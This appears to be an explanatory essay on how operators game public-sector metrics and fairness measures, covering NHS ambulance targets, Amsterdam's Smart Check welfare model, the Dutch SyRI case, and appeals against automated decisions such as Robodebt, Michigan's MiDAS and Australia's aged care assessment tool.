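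*Campbell's Law* describes one of Campbell's examples, the share of crimes that the police solve. Officers can raise this share by recording complaints only after solving them. They can also press a suspect to confess to crimes he did not commit, in return for a lighter sentence.

The economist Charles Goodhart drew a similar law from Britain's failed attempt to control inflation through money supply targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control, because people behave differently when they know what their data are for. Suppose the council with the heating grant notices that people who open the link in its text message usually go on to claim. If it starts paying its supplier for every opened link, the supplier can get more people to open it by writing a vaguer, more alarming message,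 but a smaller share of them will claim.

An operator can produce a misleading number in three ways without falsifying the log. It can improve its behaviour only where someone is measuring, change the definition of what it counts, or calculate several measures and publish the one that looks best.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 2001, the government gave each NHS hospital and ambulance service in England an annual star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers with poor ratings risked public shaming and dismissal. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03, when the target began to count heavily towards the rating, the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

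The individual response times are less reassuring. If times are recorded accurately, the number of calls reached in each successive minute should fall gradually, with some noise. Bevan and Hood show that some services had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. Government inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

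In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 Category A calls and reaches 700 within eight minutes and another 60 between eight and nine minutes. If staff change the recorded times for 50 of those 60 calls to just under eight minutes, the service's result rises from 70 to 75 per cent, although no ambulance arrived any sooner. The change can't be detected from the percentage alone, but a chart of individual response times would show 50 extra calls just under eight minutes and only ten in the following minute.

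The services could also interpret the definitions loosely. The share of emergency calls they put in Category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and differences in how ill the callers were are unlikely to explain so wide a range. The rules also left it unclear when to start timing a response. Because of quirks in the rules, some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that happened to qualify as Category A.

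Some ambulance services may have changed their behaviour only in ways that helped them meet the target. There were strong allegations that they had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes. The gain for townspeople would then have been real, but rural patients would have waited longer. At one large hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Twenty-five patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that is probably an underestimate.

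A minister who hears that a service has met its target therefore cannot tell what happened. The service may perform well in everything it does, or only in what the target covers. It may have met the target in a way that defeated the target's purpose, or its staff may have altered the figures. Bevan and Hood also fear that gaming spreads, since honest managers learn that honesty lowers their star ratings.

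The targets may still have done more good than harm. In March 2003, virtually nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 16 per cent of those waiting in Wales, which had no star ratings. Bevan (2009) argues in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets really did improve care. In an earlier paper, Bevan and Hood were more cautious, arguing that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine because nobody had audited the data systematically. The studies they cite found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations. Gaming on that scale probably cannot explain the whole difference between England and Wales, but it is enough to make any single hospital's figures doubtful.

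### How to lower a refusal rate

Making it harder to opt out can lower the refusal rate, which operators may cite as evidence that nobody is coerced. Suppose a council enrols 10,000 people in a reminder service and emails them a link to a page with a one-click opt-out button, and 300 people (3 per cent) opt out. The following year, the council enrols 10,000 similar people but puts the button behind a login that asks for a customer number and a password, and 120 people (1.2 per cent) opt out.

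The council could truthfully report that refusals have fallen by 60 per cent, even though nobody has become more willing to take part. It has changed how much work a person must do before it counts her as having refused, but in both years it calculates the rate as the number of people who opted out divided by the number enrolled. A test of statistical significance would only strengthen the false impression, because the fall is about nine times its standard error and so is almost certainly not due to chance.

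The change would show up in the completion rate, the share of visitors to the opt-out page who succeed in opting out.

| | One click | Behind a login |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Opened the opt-out page | 310 | 305 |
| Opted out | 300 | 120 |
| Refusal rate | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Completion rate | 97% | 39% |

Almost as many people tried to leave in the second year, but 185 of them gave up. The council may have a good reason for the login, such as stopping people from opting out their neighbours. It can keep the login and publish both rates.

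An outsider can calculate the completion rate only if the council logs visits to the page, and a council that wants a low refusal rate has little reason to log them. Without those logs, an auditor could phone a random sample of the people who stayed enrolled and ask whether they had wanted to leave. Paper forms, such as Hello Baby's opt-out postcards, also leave no record of people who meant to refuse but never did.

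### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

An operator can also choose among measures in good faith and still end up with a misleading number. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and tried harder than most cities to make it fair. It had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of cheating on childcare benefits.

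Amsterdam gave journalists unusual access to its welfare fraud model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistical analysis. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and their story also appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

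Officials investigating an applicant can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and in more than half of investigations they find nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, but they knew that other characteristics could stand in for these.

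The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare.

To test whether the model treated groups equally, the city had to decide what "equally" meant. The table shows the original model's results on four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that did not warrant investigation.

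| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

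An operator who wanted to deny bias against foreigners could have published only the last row, which is accurate and suggests that the model was harder on Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it considered needless investigations a burden that each group should bear equally. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency too much and the overall effect on vulnerable groups too little.

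### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The measures disagree because the groups have different base rates, which are the shares of their applications that actually warrant investigation. The figures above imply a base rate of about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. These numbers are uncertain, since the city admitted that its staff had to use subjective judgement to label the cases.

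The conflict is easier to see with rounder, invented numbers. Suppose a model has the same error rates for two groups, catching 60 per cent of the applications with serious errors in each and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with serious errors | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 |
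| Selection rate | 15% | 25% |
| False positive share | 9% | 7% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 28% |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, yet it selects far more people from Group B, and its flags are wrong far more often in Group A. The formula for the selection rate shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of faulty applications that the model catches and f its false positive rate. Then

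selection rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (t − f).

If t and f are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (t − f), which is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, which would make the model no better than random selection. Even a perfect model, with t = 1 and f = 0, would select 10 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B. To flag 20 per cent of each group, an operator would have to accept error rates that differ between the groups.

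Amsterdam's chosen measure has this problem too. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, the city would have met its standard. But at the base rates above, applicants with nothing to investigate would have had a 28 per cent chance of a wrong flag if they were Dutch and a 37 per cent chance if they were not.

Some measures of bias can improve together, although it is mathematically impossible to achieve equality on all of them at once. Flagging fewer innocent foreigners, for example, would also narrow the gap in selection rates. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

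### The reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022, the city ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Staff then rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

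The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and deserving investigation, so the model would be less likely to flag cases based on characteristics associated with nationality.

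This worked by the city's measure, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity grew too. The city did not notice because it had never tested the model for bias against parents.

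The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected to it, warning that a model that was fair to migrants on average could still be unfair to migrant women.

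The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 that scored nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right cases.

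Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher among women would be 18.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 6.9 percentage points. A pilot of this size could therefore neither prove that the model was biased against women nor support a claim that it was fair.

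Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but he wanted another year or so to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

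The city then went back to caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that he found this difficult. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but, according to the Pulitzer Center version of the story, has postponed it several times. It would be bad if the caseworkers escaped further scrutiny only because nobody calculates their false positive share every month.

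Nobody in Amsterdam appears to have cheated. The fairness figure accurately described how the reweighted model treated past applicants, but it was a poor guide to how the model would treat new ones. An outsider would not learn this from the city's entry in the national register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than current practice and judging cases better than staff do. It omits the pilot's results and dates the pilot to April to July 2023, whereas Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August.

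### Gaming by the people assessed

Operators have a reason to game the metrics they publish, and the people they assess may find it easier to game the criteria if those are public. The Dutch government used the second argument to defend SyRI, a system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law allowed public bodies to combine 17 categories of data, including debts, pensions and education. SyRI gave each person points for indicators of risk, with more points for rarer indicators, and marked anyone above a cut-off as a potential hit. Analysts then decided whom to report to the authorities. A report could stay on file for two years without the person knowing.

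The government kept the indicators and the risk model secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. The worry is reasonable, because a fraudster who knows which combination of records triggers a check can avoid that combination. The stakes were also large, since the government put welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and one billion euros, and its opponents did not dispute the figure.

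The Hague District Court (2020) agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology for it. The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records, and said that inspectors had validated the indicators, but its secrecy left the court unable to verify either statement. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased links, for example to poverty or an immigrant background, because it could process so much data and used risk profiles. Without insight into the model, the court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this. It held that the law was insufficiently transparent and verifiable and breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

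The judgment does not require governments to publish every fraud indicator. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of safeguards that would compensate for it. A government might therefore be able to keep a model secret if it let an independent body examine the model or used the sealed commitments that computer scientists have proposed, neither of which was in place for SyRI.

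Critics of secrecy also reply that criteria an operator cannot safely publish are often weak proxies for what it wants to find. One of the few indicators the government had disclosed was that a person rented several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time. A fraudster who read this could put the garages in a cousin's name and go on cheating, while an honest man who restores old cars would still look suspicious. The court noted that the government had not explained what verifiable evidence some of its other examples were based on.

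Publishing a check's criterion does little harm when people can pass the check only by obeying the law. For example, a rule might flag people who declare savings to the tax office but not to the welfare office. The easiest way to avoid this flag is to declare the savings to both, which is what the government wants.

The reply does not cover every case, because some strong evidence is also easy to game. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. An unusual number of deaths is a strong sign of murder, and statistical monitoring of patients' deaths could have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known how many deaths would trigger an alarm, he would probably have stayed below that number.

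A criterion that nobody can game may still be a bad one. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Claimants can't quickly become fluent to avoid an investigation, but a lack of fluency is still poor evidence of fraud.

Unlike SyRI's operators, Amsterdam told the public which kinds of data Smart Check used and gave reporters the model so they could score an imaginary applicant. The project failed because of bias and poor accuracy, not because applicants had learned to beat it. However, the pilot lasted only a few months, which was too short to show whether they eventually would have.

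### Defences and their costs

Operators have more opportunities to manipulate a check than the people they assess do, and they can even treat an auditor's queries differently from the public's. No single defence prevents this, and each has drawbacks.

An operator can commit to its definitions before it collects any data. For a refusal rate, the definition should include the steps a person must complete to refuse, so that adding a login counts as a change. The council could then randomly assign people to the old and new versions for a few months and publish both results. But committing to a definition also locks in its mistakes. Amsterdam could have committed to the false positive share years in advance and still have overlooked parents. Staff can also use a precise definition to work out exactly what to game, and a legal definition can lead to disputes about who it covers, as employers' use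 of New York's Local Law 144 suggests.

Publishing several measures makes gaming harder, particularly when gaming one makes another worse. An ambulance service that moved its depots into town would improve its overall response times but worsen its rural ones. A hospital that cancelled follow-up appointments would do worse on a measure of delayed follow-ups. But more measures also give an operator more to choose from. If it compares groups in 20 independent ways, it should expect about one statistically significant difference by chance, even when the model is fair. It can just as easily emphasize whichever comparison happened to turn out well. The operator should therefore name its main measure beforehand and still publish the others. Where base rates differ between groups, it must also explain which inequality it has accepted.

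Random inspection works differently because the operator cannot prepare for it. Bevan and Hood propose that governments publish how they monitor services but keep some of the details unpredictable. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera stands without knowing whether it is switched on. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and deliberate misreporting at three. Visits also let staff talk to inspectors, and inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes rarely leave without a useful tip from an employee. But visits are expensive, and when Bevan and Hood were writing, English regulators were moving towards self-assessment and data they could read from their desks.

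Random checks can also help deter gaming by the people assessed. If a welfare office investigates a small random sample of applications as well as the flagged ones, fraudsters can't be sure of avoiding investigation by studying the criteria. The office can also use the sample to estimate how many errors the model misses and how often each group makes them, which it can't do from the flagged cases alone. But random checks burden people whom nobody suspects. Amsterdam stopped visiting every applicant's home in 2007, so any random check should be as light as possible, such as a second look at the paperwork.

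Independent measurement is probably the strongest defence against unreliable metrics. In 2004–05, English hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said the same. Patients may misremember, and they may also start counting earlier than the hospital does. Some hospitals had kept people waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting the target, and those patients could reasonably include that wait. The survey could not establish which figure was right, but it revealed a discrepancy to investigate.

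Someone must pay for the second measurement, and privacy law may bar outsiders from seeing the necessary data. The reporters who studied Smart Check addressed the privacy problem by writing tests that Amsterdam ran on its own files, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests that other cities could do the same. The reporters saw no sign that Amsterdam had altered the numbers, but they had to trust the city, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A statistics office could run the tests instead, but that would give one more organisation access to people's welfare files.

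## Can people use the records to challenge a decision?

Someone who receives a debt notice usually has a few weeks and no help, whereas the reporters who tested Amsterdam's fraud model had statisticians, months to work and the city's cooperation. To challenge the decision, the recipient needs the records relevant to their case, in a form they can understand, and a reviewer who can change the result. In four schemes, two in Australia and two in the United States, people lacked at least one of these, and many waited years for a remedy.

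### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed back benefits from people it believed had under-reported their earnings, under a scheme that critics named Robodebt. The law based each fortnight's benefit on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office knew only the total each employer had paid over a year or part of a year. The Department of Human Services spread this total evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than a person's reported earnings, the department treated the difference as undeclared income.

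This goes wrong when earnings are uneven. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then loses her job and claims an unemployment benefit for the other half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $550 |
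| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | $100 |

With earnings of $1,000, her benefit would be 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $100 a fortnight. The department would therefore demand 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she had reported her earnings correctly and was entitled to every payment.

The false debt arises because a benefit can't fall below zero. In the fortnights when she earned $2,000, the formula gives −$400, but her actual benefit was $0. Averaging moves some of those earnings into fortnights where they reduce her benefit. Averaging therefore did the most harm to people who moved in and out of work, as many people on benefits do.

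Before Robodebt, staff often obtained missing payslips from employers. The new scheme left that to the recipients, who sometimes had to explain earnings from five years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the department raised a debt based on their average income. In practice, people had to disprove debts that the law required the department to establish.

Some people who challenged their debts won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged earnings could not prove a debt, even if the recipient had no payslips. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. But these were first-level rulings, which the tribunal did not publish in social security cases. The welfare department could have appealed to the second level, which did publish its rulings. Instead it accepted its losses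 and went on averaging other people's earnings. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages did not comply with the law. It also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The recipients and the Ombudsman therefore did not see the best evidence against the debts, which was in government files.

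### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013. If an employer's figures differed from a claimant's, MiDAS could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. It sometimes spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with yearly earnings.

The agency first sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefit, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest, and the state could take the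 money from wages and tax refunds.

After a federal lawsuit and pressure from members of Congress, the agency rechecked its decisions. In December 2016 it announced that 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings, or 93 per cent, did not involve fraud. A fuller review in August 2017 reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated findings. It also found that 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part were wrong, bringing the review's total to about 44,000 false accusations of fraud.

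Compensation took longer. The state had demanded nearly $20,000 from Grant Bauserman and taken his tax refunds before it admitted that he had not committed fraud. He sued in 2015, and the state argued that he had missed a six-month deadline, counting from the notice of fraud. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from the day the state took his money. In 2022 it held, by four votes to three, that people in his position could claim damages if the state had violated their right to due process under its constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

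### Houston's secret formula

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with those of other pupils in Texas. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept the formula as a trade secret. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but neither it nor the teachers could check the calculation. A teacher could see her score and a general account of the method, but she could not tell whether the score reflected her teaching, a pupil wrongly assigned to her class or a fault in the code.

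The teachers' union sued in 2014. Its expert inspected some material under court supervision but could not reproduce the scores. The court also learned that the scores depended on one another, so correcting an error in one teacher's data could change other teachers' results. The district had cited this as a reason not to correct mistakes promptly.

In May 2017 the federal court ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. Gutiérrez David (2023), in *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes*, quotes the court's description of the system as a "mysterious 'black box' impervious to challenge". The court did not order SAS to reveal its formula, but if SAS kept it secret, the district might be unable to use the scores to dismiss teachers.

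The court rejected the union's other main argument, that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions. So a public body in the United States may use a crude formula, as long as people can check how it was applied to them. The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

### An assessment that assessors cannot change

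In November 2025, Australia gave an algorithm the final say over how much home care an older person receives. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the person's priority. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the eight levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. A mistake of one level can change a person's funding by 5,300 to 20,000 dollars.

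The assessor cannot change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the launch. Opposition senator Paul Scarr traced the ban to page 37 of a user guide and objected, in *Senate Speech* (2026), that the legal rule cited there does not mention overriding. The Ombudsman later concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Both can be right, because an official needs a legal power to substitute her own decision, and the rules may not have provided one.

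Requests for internal review rose from 170 in the whole of 2024–25 to 834 in an early count and 989 in a later total given by Liao. Liao calls this a nearly sixfold rise, but the later total appears to cover only about seven months, so the monthly rate would have risen about tenfold.

By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Another 215 people withdrew, and the department found that 102 requests had no legal standing. These categories total 541, so the outcome of the other 65 is unclear. The department could report that it changed or set aside 22 per cent of finalised requests (132 ÷ 606), while a critic could cite 59 per cent by counting only the decisions it upheld, changed or set aside (132 ÷ 224). The reasons for the 215 withdrawals are not clear from either figure. Some people may have obtained a new assessment,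 and others may have given up or died.

HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that the Ombudsman's inquiry began in April with the complaints rather than the algorithm. The report, published on 26 October, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had also not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to business rules and algorithms, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions. Ombudsman Iain Anderson said in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework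 it had created.

The department said that it had tried the tool's questions 22,000 times in 2023 and used data from more than 200,000 later assessments to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The inquiry did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so the tool's error rate is still unknown.

### The four schemes compared

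| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Houston | Aged care tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What record existed? | Payslips; legal advice against averaging | Weekly earnings; employers' reports | Pupils' test results; the scoring formula | Interview answers; the scoring rules |
| Who held it? | Employers and recipients; the government | Employers; the agency | The district; SAS | The department |
| What could the person see? | The income figures and the debt | Often nothing until the state took money | The score and a general account of the method | The funding level and priority, often without the reasons |
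| What broke the decision? | The government's concession in court | A lawsuit, political pressure and a full recheck | A court ruling, then a settlement | Internal reviews in some cases; the system remains |
| How long did it take? | Over three years from the automated launch in 2016 | Almost four years from the launch to the full review | About three and a half years from the lawsuit to the settlement | Over a year so far |

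### Where challenges fail

In Michigan, many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund. By then the time to appeal had often run out. Operators can cheaply reduce the risk that people miss a notice by sending it in more than one way and treating silence as a sign that it may not have arrived. Australia wrote to people about Robodebt, but its early letters omitted the phone number of the team handling the debts.

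Other people receive a notice they cannot check. Gutiérrez David describes a 2017 Dutch ruling on software that helped officials decide whether livestock farms could emit nitrogen. The court held that farmers and others affected could not check the basis of a decision, which put them in an unequal position. Houston's teachers had the same difficulty, and according to Hindustan Times, older Australians often don't know the reasoning behind their score.

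Publishing the formula only partly helps people challenge a decision. The health department released information about its funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The national audit office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*, so the department should be able to write it out in full. A family would also need to see the answers the assessor entered and how each one affected the result. A daughter who sees "no falls in the past year" and knows it is wrong can correct it without understanding the formula.

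A record of an error is of little use to a reviewer who can't correct it. The government has added an escalation route for complex cases, but Liao reports that the algorithm still determines the final result and assessors can change only its inputs. An assessor who disagrees with a result may then be tempted to exaggerate the person's frailty until the algorithm produces the level the assessor thinks is right. The log would then contain a false description of the person and no record of the disagreement, which is what an auditor would most want to see.

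An operator can often keep a successful challenge from helping anyone else. Before Amato's case, a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her Robodebt debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt and cancelled it, which left the court nothing to decide, so hundreds of thousands of other people didn't find out whether their own debts were lawful. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found a related fault in aged care, where the department made too little use of complaints to detect problems.

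### Why few appeals may mean little

A low appeal rate does not show that decisions are accurate, though operators like to cite it as evidence. If Australia's assessments have continued at about 200,000 a year, the 989 requests for review amount to fewer than one in a hundred people assessed. People appeal only if they know about the decision, suspect a mistake, can obtain evidence and think the effort worthwhile. An operator that makes any of these harder will receive fewer appeals without becoming more accurate.

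In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 10,000 decisions and receives 100 appeals, of which 60 succeed. To calculate the number of wrong decisions, the agency would have to divide 60 by the share of wronged people who appeal and win, which it doesn't know.

| Share of wronged people who appeal and win | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 5 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 1,200 | 12% |
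| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 60% |

The success rate of appeals does not show how often decisions are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In aged care, 59 per cent of decided reviews changed the result, which is a reason to investigate but does not mean that most assessments are wrong. The sharp rise in review requests is also worrying, though a new programme and heavy press coverage might explain part of it.

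To estimate the error rate, someone has to recheck decisions that nobody contested. Michigan rechecked all of its fraud findings, but a random sample is often enough. Suppose independent assessors see 400 randomly chosen people without knowing the tool's results. If the tool's results differ from theirs in 40 cases, and the assessors are right, the error rate is about 10 per cent, give or take 3 percentage points. Experts may disagree about what a person needs, so two of them should assess at least some of the same people.

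### Making one win count for others

Publishing rulings is among the cheapest remedies. If Carney's decisions had been public in 2017, with names removed, legal aid lawyers could have cited them in every similar case. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-level social security rulings that reach significant legal conclusions or affect policy. The tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 must publish such decisions. But someone still has to recognise that a ruling is significant, which may be hard when the dispute is over one person's $2,000 debt.

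A published ruling also helps only people who find it and act on it. Operators can avoid this problem by automatically correcting similar cases. In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund 721 million Australian dollars on some 470,000 Robodebt debts, without requiring people to prove their cases individually. Automatic correction requires a log of the rule or method behind every decision, so that the operator can list everyone affected by a faulty one. Houston's scores would have been harder to repair, because correcting one score could change others.

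Group actions let people share the cost of lawyers and experts, and make it harder for an operator to end a case by paying off one claimant. In 2021 a court approved a Robodebt settlement that included 112 million dollars in compensation. The judge did not think the evidence showed that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered more documents, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars, over four times the original compensation. But group actions are slow, and the money usually arrives long after people have missed the rent or gone without care.

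### Do human reviewers catch errors?

An override could correct a mistake before it does harm, if the person using it can recognise the mistake. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings with human involvement were wrong, compared with 85 per cent of the fully automated ones. This suggests that human involvement helped, although the cases may have differed in other ways and an error rate of 44 per cent is still very high. Michigan later changed its law so that an employee must examine the facts before the agency finds someone guilty of fraud.

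Better evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County that sometimes showed miscalculated risk scores to staff who answer calls about possible child abuse. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could do this because they had other information about the family, including what the caller said.

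*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode its recommendation, while the rest did better. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies expect.

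The aged care tool is nonetheless a promising candidate for an override. The assessor has spoken to the person and may have noticed things the questions leave out, such as a husband who is too ill to help. The tool also has known weaknesses. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease because the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently they needed care.

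The department defends its standard method as a consistent way to distribute limited funding. This is a serious argument, because two assessors might treat the same person differently, and a confident family might persuade one of them to be generous. If the budget is fixed, extra money for one person also means a longer wait for someone else. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of care in June. But it also reports an MP's statement that the government had underspent by 1.4 billion dollars in the last financial year, which suggests that money was not the only constraint.

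Assessors can override the tool without making decisions inconsistent. They could give a written reason each time, and the log could record both the tool's result and theirs. An auditor could then check whether some assessors override far more often than others, whether the same question repeatedly causes problems, and whether a second assessor agrees with the override.

### The Australian bills

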